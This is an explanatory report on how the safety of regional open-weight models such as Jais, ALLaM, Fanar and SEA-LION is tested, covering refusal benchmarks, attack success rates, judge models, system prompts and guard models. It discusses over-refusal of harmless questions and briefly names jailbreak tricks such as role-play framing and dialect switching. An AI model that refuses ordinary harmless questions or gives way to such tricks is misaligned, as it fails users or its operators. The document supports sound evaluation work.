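# Published safety testing of regional-language open models such as Jais, SEA-LION and Aya

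## What are regional open models, and how is their safety tested?

Regional open models are language models that universities, companies and public bodies build or adapt for the languages of one region, or for many under-served languages at once. Their builders publish the weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that are set during training and shape the model's behaviour. After such an open-weight release, anyone can download the model, run it privately, alter it and pass it on, and the builder cannot recall it.

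The largest developers train mostly on English, which leaves a gap in other languages for regional developers to fill. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on Qatar's Arabic model, puts English at about 46% of web text and Arabic at about 0.5%, although more than 400 million people speak Arabic. Safety training is also mostly in English. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), a safety test for Arabic models, cites earlier work in which models that reliably refused a harmful request in English gave unsafe answers to the same request in another language. The paper adds that most Arabic speakers are likely to use their own regional variety with a chatbot, whereas earlier tests either used Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the formal written language, or did not label the variety.

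Developers publish very different amounts about how they handled safety. *Jais 2* (Gosal, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), the report on an Emirati Arabic model, has about nine pages on safety. The model card (the short document that accompanies a release) for AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, a leading Southeast Asian model, includes a warning that the model "has not been aligned for safety".

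### The main families

In the table, "B" stands for billions of parameters. A dash means the documents discussed in this section don't give that detail, which doesn't necessarily mean the builder withheld it.

| Family | Builder and country | Funder or parent body | Recent version | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 | MBZUAI and Inception (UAE), Cerebras (US) | G42, for Inception | 8B and 70B, December 2025 | From scratch |
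| Jais 3 | MBZUAI and Inception42, UAE | — | Six models, 0.9B to 375B, October 2026 | K2 Horizon, MBZUAI's own |
| ALLaM | SDAIA, later HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | Public Investment Fund, for HUMAIN | ALLaM 2, 7B | — |
| Fanar | QCRI, Qatar | Hamad Bin Khalifa University | Fanar-27B, March 2026 | Gemma-3-27B (Google) |
| Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute, UAE | Abu Dhabi government | Falcon-H1-Arabic, 3B, 7B and 34B, 2026 | Falcon-H1, its own |
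| SEA-LION | AI Singapore | Singapore's National Research Foundation | v4.5, 27B, May 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) |
| Aya | Cohere and Cohere Labs, Canada | Cohere | Tiny Aya Global, 3.35B, 2026 | Its own |
| Latam-GPT | CENIA, Chile, with regional partners | — | SFT 1.0, 70B, May 2026 | Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) |
| InkubaLM | Lelapa AI, South Africa | Lelapa AI | 0.4B, 2024 | From scratch |

MBZUAI is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Its partner Inception belongs to the Emirati technology group G42, according to MBZUAI (2025). Jais 3 is so new that most public information about it comes from press coverage. The Emirati newspaper الإمارات اليوم (Emarat Al Youm), in *«جيس 3».. منظومة ذكاء اصطناعي للكلام والكتابة والوكلاء بـ «العربية»* (2026), reported that all Jais 3 models build on K2 Horizon, a set of general models from MBZUAI. Combs (2026), in *UAE's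 AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*, covered the launch of K2 Horizon a month earlier.

Hugging Face's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* describes the three sizes of Falcon's Arabic model. The details for Aya come from a copy of its model card in rita-cohere's *iolai-tiny-aya-global*. The card lists more than 70 languages, including Hausa, Yoruba, Amharic and Zulu, so Aya is also an African-language model even though a Canadian company builds it.

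Saudi Arabia's position is less clear because its national champion, HUMAIN, can evidently buy models as well as train them. In September 2026 it announced humain-m3, an Arabic model it had commissioned from the developer MiniMax (TradeArabia, *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax*, 2026).

### From scratch or adapted

The weights a regional model starts from matter more for its safety than the country it comes from. The Jais 2 team started with untrained weights and trained them on more than 600 billion tokens (word fragments) of Arabic, plus 1.6 trillion tokens of other web text, mathematics and code. How Jais 2 responds to harmful requests therefore depends mostly on that team's own choices, although Google's Gemini wrote explanatory answers for part of the safety data.

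An adapted model starts from another developer's finished model. Featherless' *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0* (2026), a hosting company's summary of the release, describes continued pre-training of Llama 3.1 70B on about 297 billion tokens from 20 Latin American countries, followed by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example requests with the desired answers. For SEA-LION v4.5, AI Singapore used distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce a larger model's output probabilities, and then merged models. The starting model and the larger model were both Qwen models, so SEA-LION v4.5 could have picked up Qwen's behavior from either one.

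The attraction is cost. Fanar-27B needed about 120 billion tokens of further training, where the previous generation of Fanar had used about a trillion.

An adapted model starts with whatever safety tuning its base model had, which depends on the version the builder chose. Developers often release both a pre-trained version, which only continues text, and a chat version trained to refuse some requests. An adapted model inherits refusals only if it was built on the chat version. AI Singapore lists switchable reasoning modes among the features its model inherits from Qwen3.6, which suggests it used the chat version. The model therefore probably inherited Qwen's refusals too, regardless of what AI Singapore's warning implies about its own training. Featherless lists Latam-GPT's base model only as "Llama 3.1 70B", which doesn't show which version was used.

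Safety tuning inherited from a base model can also weaken, because later training changes the same weights. An adapted model's safety score alone cannot show whether its refusals come from the base model's tuning or from the later training. To find out, a tester would have to run the same prompts on the base model and compare the results.

Models with the same family name can be built in different ways, so a safety result for one Jais release is weak evidence about the next. According to Hugging Face's *Jais Family Model Card*, an earlier Jais release included both models trained from scratch and models adapted from Llama 2. Jais 2 was trained from scratch, and Jais 3 builds on K2 Horizon.

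### One harmful request, five places to act

Builders can first affect how a model answers harmful requests by filtering its data before training. If they remove pages that explain prescription fraud, for example, an Arabic model has less to draw on when someone asks in Moroccan dialect how to forge a doctor's prescription. Builders who adapt an existing model can filter only the text they add. Latam-GPT's builders could filter their 297 billion tokens, but Meta had already chosen Llama's training data. Builders can also add text to the training data. The Jais 2 team, for instance, turned collections of offensive Arabic into examples that explain why a phrase is offensive.

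During SFT, the builder pairs requests like this one with an example answer, perhaps a short refusal and a suggestion to see a doctor. Training adjusts the weights until similar requests draw similar answers. In a regional model, refusals learned from MSA examples may not hold when the same request is written in Moroccan Arabic.

Preference training uses two answers to the same request, one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Jais 2 was also trained with GRPO, a related method that scores several answers to one prompt against each other. If the refusal is always marked as better, the model may start refusing harmless requests, such as a pharmacist asking how to spot a forgery.

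A system prompt, by contrast, does not change the model's weights. It is a block of standing instructions that whoever runs the model places before the user's message. Its effect can be large. On one Arabic test, the average share of safe answers from Jais 2 70B rose from 88.3% to 95.6% when Gosal and colleagues added a safety prompt.

The last safeguard is a guard model, a separate classifier that screens the request before the main model processes it, or the answer before it reaches the user. Some guards check the answer only once it is complete, while others label each token as it appears, so the system can stop an answer midway. Qatar's FanarGuard, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 468,000 Arabic and English prompt-response pairs, checks both inputs and outputs on the Fanar platform.

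Filtering, SFT and preference training all affect the weights, so their effects are included when someone downloads the model. The system prompt and the guard are separate, and the person downloading the model has to set them up. The builders of Jais 2 70B run a chat app, where they control the system prompt and any guard, and also publish the weights on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. A builder can publish its system prompt or its guard's weights too, but someone still has to connect them to the model. The safety tuning in the weights is only a default, since anyone who has them can train the model to stop refusing.

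Preslav Nakov, one of the leaders of the Jais project, told Aletihad (2026) that "One safety mechanism is never enough", because every safeguard has its limits. That is a fair argument for using several safeguards, but it also means that a downloaded model on its own can be much less protected than the app of the same name. A published safety score is hard to interpret without knowing whether the tester used the download or the app.

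### Refusal tests, over-refusal tests and red-teaming

A refusal test gives a model a fixed list of harmful prompts. People, a guard model or a judge model (a language model used as a grader) then label the answers. SalamahBench has 8,270 such prompts, each in Modern Standard Arabic and in Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic, for a total of 49,620. Every version of a prompt is meant to carry the same intent, so differences between the answers can reasonably be attributed to the wording. Abdelnasser and colleagues also set the models' sampling temperature to zero to limit random variation between runs.

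A model can pass a safety test without refusing. When asked for help forging a prescription, for example, it might explain the harm that forged prescriptions do and suggest a clinic, and most graders would call that answer safe. The share of refusals and the share of unsafe answers therefore need not add up to 100%.

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a refusal test but be useless. Over-refusal tests detect this problem with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as the pharmacist's question about spotting forgeries. One Arabic dataset, adapted from a Chinese set called Do-Not-Answer, contains direct harmful prompts, disguised harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes. SalamahBench draws on it but leaves out the harmless group, so a model with a low score there could still refuse ordinary questions. Abdelnasser and colleagues therefore treat the refusal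 rate as a description of behaviour rather than a primary measure of safety.

In red-teaming, people or programs attack a model without a fixed list of prompts, changing their approach until something works. For example, they may wrap a harmful request in a role-play or switch dialect halfway through. This produces a catalogue of the model's weaknesses, but any success rate depends on the attackers' skill and patience as well as on the model, so two builders' red-team figures are rarely comparable. Some fixed lists include prompts that use known tricks, which is useful, but a model can resist all of those and still fail against a new one.

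Other tests reported as safety evaluations measure how well a model recognizes harmful content. AraTrust consists of 522 multiple-choice questions, and the Jais 2 team used another Arabic dataset, AraSafe, to test whether the model could label prompts as safe or harmful. SEA-LION's evaluation includes a similar toxicity-detection task. These scores are useful, but a model may correctly label the prescription request as harmful and still answer it when a user asks.

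### How the scores work

The usual headline figure from a refusal test is the attack success rate (ASR), where lower is better:

ASR = unsafe responses / all responses

Two companion figures count refusals, one on harmful prompts and one on harmless prompts:

Refusal rate = refusals / all harmful prompts

Over-refusal rate = refusals / all harmless prompts

Some builders report the share of safe responses instead of the ASR. This is 100% minus the ASR if every response must be labelled either safe or unsafe. Some guard models also have a middle label, "controversial", for responses whose harm depends on context, which only a strict ASR counts as unsafe. Choosing between a strict and a loose ASR can change a model's result by more than the difference between two models. For Karnak 1, a 41B Arabic model, one guard model labelled 4,531 of the 49,620 responses unsafe and 5,292 controversial,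 so the same responses give a loose ASR of 9.1% and a strict ASR of 19.8%.

A plain ASR also depends on which prompts the compilers happened to collect. If most of them concern hate speech, the score mostly reflects hate speech. Macro-averaged ASR removes that weighting. The tester works out an ASR for each harm category separately and takes the plain mean, with *k* as the number of categories:

Macro-averaged ASR = (ASR₁ + ASR₂ + … + ASRₖ) / k

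Take an invented model and a test of 1,000 prompts, in which self-harm is a small category that the model handles badly.

| Category | Prompts | Unsafe responses | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Hate speech | 300 | 9 | 3% |
| Fraud | 250 | 5 | 2% |
| Self-harm | 50 | 20 | 40% |

The plain ASR is 42 / 1,000, or 4.2%, which looks reassuring. The macro-averaged ASR is (2 + 3 + 2 + 40) / 4, or 11.75%, which at least suggests a problem. Neither figure shows how often real users would get unsafe answers, because their requests come in a different mix.

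The macro average, however, is sensitive to noise in small categories. If five more self-harm answers turned out unsafe, the plain ASR would rise by half a percentage point and the macro average by two and a half. Abdelnasser and colleagues found that ALLaM 2's strict macro-averaged ASR was 7.4% in MSA and 8.3% in Moroccan Arabic, so the dialect looked slightly riskier. But the Moroccan figure included an ASR of 40.4% in one small category, intellectual property. With that category removed from both averages, the Moroccan average drops to about 5.1%, which is about 0.8 points below the MSA average.

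## What did the builders of Jais publish about its safety?

The first Jais chat models, released in 2023, got most of their safety tuning from English data. For Arabic, the builders translated Do-Not-Answer, a set of about 6,000 questions that could provoke harmful output, each paired with a harmless reply. They added about 1,000 Arabic examples on religion and politics, partly to teach the models to avoid certain discussions. To show that the tuning worked, they published answers to five harmful requests before and after tuning, but they did not publish an attack success rate.

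Ashraf, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation*, describe further safeguards on the public Jais service. The builders trained one classifier for hate speech and another for offensive language. If either flagged a message, or if the message contained a word on a keyword list, the user got a refusal and the message never reached the model. The hate-speech classifier labelled 96.6% of its validation examples correctly, but its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 81.0%. That gap probably means that hateful messages were a small share of the data, so the classifier could miss a fair number of them and still have high accuracy.

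### The Arabic LLM Safeguard benchmark

That 2024 paper mainly introduced a new test, the Arabic LLM Safeguard benchmark, which later supplied most of Jais 2's safety scores. All five authors worked at MBZUAI, one of the institutions behind Jais, and two of them, Yuxia Wang and Preslav Nakov, are also core contributors to Jais 2. The benchmark is therefore not an outside test of Jais, though that doesn't make it a bad one.

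The dataset has 5,799 prompts, of which 2,726 concern general harms such as illegal activity, hate speech and invasion of privacy. Native speakers translated these from a Chinese dataset by way of English and replaced the local details. For example, a request for confidential files from Tencent became a request for files from Almarai, a Saudi food company.

The other 3,073 prompts are about Arab politics, culture and history. The researchers started with 1,024 blunt questions, such as whether Algeria's intelligence service tortures political detainees, then wrote a disguised version and a harmless look-alike of each. The general prompts come in the same three versions. In all, 1,923 prompts, a third of the test, are harmless.

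Ashraf and colleagues say one native speaker drafted the regional questions, with 22 Arabic-speaking countries in mind. The Jais 2 team later attributed the questions to 22 native speakers, which looks like a mistake.

GPT-4o graded the answers using a short list of yes/no questions for each type of risk. On contested subjects it went through the list twice, once from a government's point of view and once from the opposition's. MBZUAI's *Testing LLMs safety in Arabic from two perspectives* (2025) explains that the user's position in society can affect whether an answer about politics is harmful. In one example, Jais was asked whether the Lebanese government ignores corruption, and it replied that the government acts against corrupt officials. GPT-4o labelled this answer safe from the government's point of view and unsafe from the opposition's. When a reworded prompt asked for examples of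 corruption, Jais gave some, and GPT-4o swapped the two labels.

Grading twice is a reasonable way to handle disputed subjects, and it exposes a model that always takes the government's side. But on political repression, the government's list includes a question about whether the answer refutes the claims against the government, while the opposition's list includes one about whether it confirms the opposition's account. No answer can do both, so even a well-sourced answer about torture is likely to look unsafe to one side.

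The first results, as the share of harmful answers, were:

| Model | General harms | Regional, government view | Regional, opposition view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 54.9% | 33.5% |
| Jais 30B (web service) | 17.7% | 58.2% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 23.1% | 56.0% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.5% | 77.5% | 53.1% |
| AceGPT 7B | 35.3% | 62.7% | 40.0% |

Jais came second on general harms, but Ashraf and colleagues tested it through the official web service to assess the whole system's defenses, and the downloadable weights might have done worse. Jais also gave the shortest answers, averaging 71 words compared with 179 for GPT-4o, and tended to refuse blunt questions outright.

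Jais gave 2,273 harmful answers (39%) from the government's point of view and 1,721 (30%) from the opposition's. MBZUAI's total of nearly 4,000 adds the two together, so it counts every harmful answer to a general prompt twice.

### Safety data for Jais 2

*Jais 2*, published in December 2025, describes two sets of safety training data. For the first, the builders gathered 30 public datasets of offensive Arabic, inspected each one and discarded any that contained even a few bad samples, which left 205,125 examples. They then gave Gemini each sentence with its existing label and prompted it to generate an explanation, in Modern Standard Arabic, of why the sentence was or wasn't offensive, and to mark whether the label was right. Removing the inconsistent examples left 136,393.

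The explanations are a good idea, since training only on the labels "offensive" and "not offensive" does little to prepare a model to explain its judgements to users. The filtering is harder to judge. Some of the disagreements were surely labelling mistakes, but others may have been sarcasm or dialect insults that Gemini misclassified, and those are the cases an Arabic specialist model most needs to learn.

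The second set is more directly about refusals. It has about 116,000 synthetic question-and-answer pairs, roughly 50,000 on general harms and 66,000 on regional subjects. The team wrote a list of instructions for each of 30 risk types and put it in the prompt that generated the pairs. The questions were supposed to be challenging or accusatory, and the answers calm and safe. For questions about sovereignty, the team told the generator to be balanced and to describe the country's legal, historical or strategic claims fairly. For questions about inequality, they told it to refer to government programmes, but also to support marginalized groups' views where the data back them up. Both lists end with an instruction to refuse if the generator can't follow the rest. The team doesn't name the model that wrote the pairs or mention any human review of them.

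The 30 risk types come from the Safeguard benchmark. The team kept its five general types and split its eight regional types into 25 narrower ones. They decided where to split by checking whether each type covered all the topics in the benchmark's questions. Using the benchmark made sense because it was the most detailed list of Arab political and cultural sensitivities they had.

The drawback is that a good score on the benchmark is then weaker evidence of how the model handles subjects the benchmark leaves out. The team had studied the test questions before generating the training data, and they don't mention checking whether any of the 116,000 generated questions closely resembled a test prompt. The score is therefore best read as a measure of how well Jais 2 learned this material.

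### A rewritten question and a new judge

Ashraf and colleagues reported that between 25% and 56% of the answers in Arabic were harmful, compared with under 4% in English and Chinese. The Jais 2 team doubted this and repeated the test with GPT-4o as the judge. They read a random sample of the answers and found that many of those marked unsafe were harmless. They don't give the size of the sample, the number of readers or the share wrongly marked unsafe.

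The original paper offers some support for the complaint. Ashraf and colleagues found that a human annotator agreed with only 54.8% of GPT-4o's "unsafe" labels in Arabic. However, that comparison covered the general harms, and the Jais team changed only the regional questions.

The team changed the first question on each regional list, which had asked whether the model refused to answer. That question doesn't appear in the lists that Ashraf and colleagues printed, so it may come from their code. The new version still counts a refusal, but it also counts an "unbiased, politically correct response that does not attack any of the parties mentioned". The team then replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the judge for all later tests.

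The new wording seems to have had a large effect. In the first results, 58.2% of Jais 30B's answers to regional questions were unsafe from the government's point of view. The Jais 2 team reported 12.9% for a 30B chat model from the same family. On general harms, where the team reported no change to the questions, the rate changed little, from 17.7% to 20.0%. Between two versions of AceGPT, the rate fell from 62.7% to 33.9% on regional questions but only from 35.3% to 32.8% on general ones. These aren't controlled comparisons, since the models differ and the first Jais result came from the web service. Still, they suggest that most of the improvement on regional questions came from the new wording and not from the new judge.

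The new wording is probably fairer. A test that gives credit for refusing but not for a balanced answer encourages builders to make chatbots that won't discuss Arab politics at all. But a judge may well count an accurate answer as an attack if it reflects badly on one party. The builders also changed the test before grading their own model on it. There is little sign that they chose the wording to flatter Jais 2, since they applied the change to every model and Jais 2 didn't come first. The wording did suit Jais 2 in one respect, because the instructions for its training data had asked for the same kind of balanced, uncharged answer.

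The team's only argument for GPT-5 is that GPT-4o raised too many false alarms. They published no comparison of GPT-5's labels with those of human readers, so we can't tell whether GPT-5 misses harmful answers instead. They also didn't publish Jais 2's score under the original question and judge, which would have let readers compare the old results with the new ones.

Other questions stayed much as they were, including some that have little to do with harm. On regional disputes, the judge checks whether the answer confirms the country's narrative, affirms its sovereign rights and historical claims, and stresses its national interests. There is an argument for this, since a public chatbot that disputes a country's borders can get its operator into trouble, and local sensitivity is part of the reason for building a regional model. But a one-sided answer can score better on these questions than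 a fair-minded one. If two Arab countries claim the same island, no answer can affirm both claims. A high score in this category may reflect deference to governments as much as safety.

These questions also fit poorly with the rewritten question, which asks for an unbiased answer. The team doesn't explain how it combines the judge's yes/no answers into a single label. A balanced answer counts as safe if a yes to the first question is enough, but if every question needs a yes, the model also has to take the country's side.

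### The scores

The team's overall average combines five scores. Three are the shares of safe answers on the Safeguard benchmark, one for general harms and one for each of the two political points of view. The other two are accuracy on AraSafe and AraTrust.

In *AraSafe*, Mubarak, Mohamed and Hawasly (2025) collected 12,000 human-written Arabic prompts, and two experts sorted each into one of nine categories. The Jais team's labelling test used about 24,000 prompts, half of them synthetic. *AraTrust* reports that an earlier 13B Jais model struggled to reach 60% on its multiple-choice test.

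| Model | General | Government | Opposition | AraSafe | AraTrust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 8B | 80.78 | 90.24 | 94.96 | 87.86 | 85.44 | 87.86 |
| Fanar-1 9B | 88.15 | 97.35 | 99.29 | 92.18 | 87.55 | 92.90 |
| Jais 2 70B | 82.80 | 88.66 | 93.34 | 88.32 | 90.22 | 88.67 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 86.32 | 97.42 | 99.29 | 94.89 | 86.02 | 92.79 |
| Jais Adapted 70B (older) | 80.63 | 90.47 | 97.71 | 91.41 | 81.80 | 88.40 |

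In the table published by the Jais team, Jais 2 8B came fourth among the 21 models with up to 13B parameters, behind Qatar's Fanar-1, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Cohere's Command R7B Arabic. Jais 2 70B came third of ten larger models, behind two Qwen models.

Jais 2 70B compares less favorably with the older Jais Adapted 70B, which scored almost the same on average. The older model did better from both political points of view, even though the team had built more than half of the new question-and-answer pairs around regional subjects. Jais 2 70B did better on general harms and on AraTrust. On AraSafe, where a model only has to recognize harmful prompts, it ranked eighth of ten, so the 136,393 examples of offensive language don't seem to have helped much there.

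The average also counts the same regional prompts twice, once from each side, so political answers make up two-fifths of the score. One bad result can greatly lower a model's average. The preview version of ALLaM 7B beat Jais 2 8B in all three Safeguard columns but averaged 80.83 because it scored 45.03% on AraSafe. About 45% of the AraSafe prompts are safe, so a model that labeled every prompt safe would score about the same.

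More worrying is what the average hides about general harms. The team published counts of unsafe answers by category, and Ashraf and colleagues published the number of prompts in each. Together they give these rates for Jais 2 70B without a system prompt:

| General harm | Prompts | Unsafe answers | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 473 | 30 | 6.3% |
| Overreliance and other chatbot harms | 349 | 22 | 6.3% |
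| Malicious uses | 734 | 268 | 36.5% |
| Discrimination, toxicity and hate | 531 | 57 | 10.7% |
| Information hazards | 639 | 92 | 14.4% |

More than a third of Jais 2's answers about malicious uses, the category that covers help with illegal activities, were judged unsafe. Jais 2 isn't unusual, as Qwen2.5 32B gave 267 unsafe answers in this category and Fanar-1 gave 216. The judge may also be strict, because one of the original questions for this category is whether the information could cause "any degree of harm" if misused. Even so, this result is much more concerning than the average of 88.67.

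Of the 70B model's 351 answers that were unsafe from the government's point of view, 118 were about repression. If the team kept the rest of the original list for that subject, some of those answers may have counted as unsafe only because they didn't refute an accusation.

For three rival models, the chart with these counts contradicts the results table. The chart shows Llama 3.1 8B giving 889 answers that were unsafe from the government's point of view, or roughly 29% of about 3,100 regional prompts, but the table lists it as 92.25% safe. The 889 matches the table's score for Hala-9B instead. Similarly, the chart's counts for SILMA-9B match the table's scores for Cohere's Aya 23 8B, and its counts for Command R7B Arabic match the scores for Yehia-7B. The matches hold for general harms and for both points of view, so someone probably mixed up the labels in either the chart or the table.

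The chart and the table give the same figures for Jais 2, but its ranking could still change. If the chart is correct for Command R7B Arabic, that model's average drops from 89.37 to about 87.0, just below Jais 2 8B. The table in the August 2026 version of *Jais 2* has the same scores.

### What the safety prompt changed

The gain that a safety prompt gave Jais 2 70B also comes from the Safeguard benchmark. In terms of unsafe answers, the average fell from 11.73% to 4.37%:

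(11.73 − 4.37) / 11.73 = 62.7%

The team wrote that the prompt reduced unsafe outputs by "more than two-thirds", and the phrase is still in the August 2026 version. The reduction is 63% when percentages are averaged and about 65% when individual answers are counted, both slightly less than two-thirds. The phrase may come from averaging the reductions in the three parts of the test, which gives 73%.

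| Jais 2 70B, share unsafe | Without prompt | With prompt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harms | 17.20% | 12.00% | 30% |
| Regional, government view | 11.34% | 0.87% | 92% |
| Regional, opposition view | 6.66% | 0.23% | 97% |
| Average | 11.73% | 4.37% | 63% |

The prompt almost eliminated unsafe answers about regional politics but reduced them far less for crime, hate speech and privacy, where about one answer in eight was still unsafe. The 8B model improved less overall, as its share of unsafe answers fell from 11.34% to 7.79%, a relative drop of about 31%.

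The pattern probably comes from the Arabic text of the prompt, which instructs Jais to be completely neutral on political and cultural subjects and to give short, general answers that avoid details and mention no parties or viewpoints. An answer that names no one is unlikely to attack anyone, so it should easily pass the rewritten first question. The model may have become safer mainly by saying less, which could be sensible for a public service but would give very little to a student who asks about the causes of a civil war. The team didn't publish a measure of how useful the answers were with the prompt on.

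The English text is not a translation of the Arabic. It has no instruction to avoid naming parties or viewpoints, and it covers practical dangers in more detail, with explicit refusals for explosives, toxic agents, weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The Arabic text has only a general ban on information that could cause harm or break the law. The team doesn't specify whether the tests used one text or both. If they used only the Arabic text, adding the English list of dangers to it might be an easy way to improve the result on general harms.

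Users also don't get the improvement just by downloading the model. The sample code in Inception's *Jais-2-8B-Chat*, the model card for the smaller model, has a system prompt that only asks for formal, clear Arabic.

### What the team did not report

*Jais 2* doesn't mention human red-teaming, outside testers or an over-refusal rate in its sections on safety, preference training and limitations, and neither does the 8B model card. The team may have done some of this work without publishing it. The only human check they describe was of the judge's labels. Other groups later tested Jais models with two Arabic safety tests, SalamahBench and ASAS.

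The missing over-refusal rate is the strangest of these gaps, because the team already had the prompts to measure it. A third of the Safeguard prompts are harmless, and the totals for general harms only add up if the team included them. The published scores count only whether each answer was safe. On the regional questions, a refusal satisfies the rewritten first question, so a model that declined a harmless question about an election could score the same as one that answered it well. Counting refusals on those 1,923 harmless prompts would have shown how much of Jais 2's safety came from refusing ordinary users' harmless questions.

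The team also doesn't disclose whether any of its preference training data dealt with harmful requests. In the report's introduction, it credits DPO and GRPO with helping to ensure "safety alignment". In the section on preference training, it describes more than 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers in categories such as general conversation, Arabic, mathematics and instruction following. It doesn't name safety as a category, though the list may not be complete. The gains it reports from DPO are in following instructions and in a general comparison of answer quality.

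All three safety tests are in Arabic, although Jais 2 is bilingual. The team published no safety score for English and no results for jailbreaks that develop over several turns, and they don't mention any successor to the 2023 filters. The only safeguards described in the safety section are the training data and the system prompt, though the Jais 2 chat app may well have a guard model or a keyword list.

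Inception's model card also reports a harmlessness score of 68.88% for Jais 2 8B on AraGen, a general test of Arabic answers. This is the highest in the card's table, but it adds little evidence about how Jais 2 handles harmful requests. For 13 of the 14 models listed, harmlessness is within a percentage point of correctness, and for several the two are identical, so the score seems to measure mostly whether the answer was right.

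## What did the builders of ALLaM, Fanar and Falcon publish?

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) had people check ALLaM's preference data by hand, but the main report gives no refusal test results. That report, *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024), describes four models. Three, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, started from Llama 2, and a second 7B model was trained from scratch. SDAIA used the pre-trained version of Llama 2, not Meta's chat version, so ALLaM's refusals must come mostly from SDAIA's own training.

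Little of that training happened early on. The team removed spam and duplicates from its Arabic web pages but doesn't describe a filter for harmful content, and it acknowledges that toxic and unsafe text may remain. For supervised fine-tuning, it used about six million examples in Arabic and English. The subjects it lists include history, politics, religion and computer science, but not safety. The team found that after this stage the models "were terse and had limited guardrails".

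Preference training was meant to fix that. The prompts came from early testers and from a hand-picked set covering what the team calls "attack vectors", along with subjects such as illegal activities, human rights, religion and ethical dilemmas. The team paired each prompt with a good answer and a bad one. Some good answers came from testers' feedback, and a model wrote the rest, which people then checked. The bad answers came from ALLaM itself or a similar model. Nobody checked that they were worse, because the team expected the good answers to be better almost every time.

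This produced 25,854 examples in the two languages. The team then sampled ten more bad answers per prompt, which brought the total to 245,000 after filtering but added no new prompts. By contrast, the Jais 2 team used about 116,000 synthetic safety examples and doesn't mention human review. SDAIA was cautious because, in early experiments, a few flawed examples were enough to make a model repeat itself or produce nonsense. Bari and colleagues don't say how many of the 25,854 examples were about harm, and the number could be small.

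### ALLaM's safety tests

The report lists four benchmarks under "Safety and Alignment". Hendrycks Ethics tests moral judgement, ACVA tests agreement with Arab cultural values, and TruthfulQA and an Arabic counterpart, AraTruthfulQA, test whether a model repeats common falsehoods. None of them measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. ALLaM 70B scored 76.2% on Ethics, 79.0% on ACVA, 58.8% on TruthfulQA and 38.4% on AraTruthfulQA.

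Human raters also compared ALLaM 13B with other models on 70 two-turn Arabic conversations, ten of them about ethics. They were told that a good answer contains no toxicity, hate speech or bias, but they recorded only which answer was better overall, so the results can't be turned into a safety score.

The attack prompts suggest that somebody at least tried to attack ALLaM before its release, but the report doesn't give the number of attackers, their method or their success rate. *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (Abed, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later human red-teaming study that included ALLaM 7B. Three of ALLaM's core contributors helped run the study, which was published from another organisation, AI Astrolabe.

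In its defence, SDAIA's team wrote that ALLaM had "comprehensive safety training during the alignment phase" and that no set of trials can cover every use. It also gave developers some of the responsibility, writing that they "must conduct thorough safety evaluations and make specific adjustments". That is reasonable advice for an open-weight model, but a refusal score would have given those developers a starting point. This concerns the 2024 models, and ALLaM 2 may well have been trained differently.

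### Fanar's first generation

The Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) published its first account of the Fanar models, *Fanar* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), in January 2025. The paper describes Fanar Star (7B), which QCRI trained from scratch, and Fanar Prime (9B), which it adapted from Google's Gemma 2 9B base model.

Most of the SFT data came from public collections. QCRI sorted the examples by the skill each taught, using a list of 11 skills to which it had added safety. It scored the examples for quality, translated the best ones into Arabic and removed those that clashed with cultural or religious values. That left about 2.5 million examples, and larger models then generated nearly a million more, mainly to make the answers fit an Arab setting. The report doesn't give a separate count of safety examples.

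When QCRI mixed general examples with those that needed cultural judgement, the model got worse at the cultural ones. QCRI therefore fine-tuned the model in two rounds and saved the value-sensitive examples for the second, which used a lower learning rate. It then trained the model on about 250,000 preference pairs, balanced between Arabic and English.

QCRI used Llama 3.1 405B as a judge model to help choose the better answers. To check the judge, QCRI had people compare about 700 pairs of answers to prompts where users had disliked Fanar's reply. The judge's choices matched theirs about 87% of the time. For delicate cultural questions, QCRI relied on users' choices instead. These checks covered general and cultural preferences, so they don't show how well the judge identifies dangerous answers.

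External testers used a trial version of Fanar throughout development, and some of the replies they disliked became training data. This feedback is useful but differs from red-teaming, because testers may dislike a reply for reasons unrelated to safety. The hosted Fanar service also had a safety filter in front of its models.

### What changed with Fanar-27B

Fanar's second generation has more training aimed directly at attacks. *Fanar 2.0*, by Abbas and colleagues, reports that the team collected examples to strengthen the model against new jailbreaks. The team also built adversarial prompts that try to override the model's identity, system policies or safety limits, and paired them with answers that follow the rules.

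The report gives no exact size for either set. Each skill-specific set had several thousand to tens of thousands of examples, while the main SFT stage used nearly four million, so the jailbreak examples were probably a small share of the total.

Fanar-27B's preference training used 280,000 pairs. For cultural subjects, the team needed plausible bad answers as well as good ones. Ordinary chat models often won't write the bad ones, so the team used "uncensored" models, including versions of Dolphin and WizardLM, which other developers had trained not to refuse. It also took answers that users had disliked in the live service and paired them with better ones. A panel of larger models scored the synthetic examples, and the team kept a pair only if the scores of its two answers differed by at least one point.

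The last step, a merge, could have undone some of this work. QCRI averaged the weights of three versions of the model: 40% from its main preference-trained version, 40% from a version labelled as fine-tuned for reasoning, and 20% from another preference-trained version. If the reasoning version had skipped preference training, as its label suggests, the merged model may have kept less of what was learned from the preference pairs. QCRI reports no safety scores from before the merge, so the merge's effect on safety is unknown.

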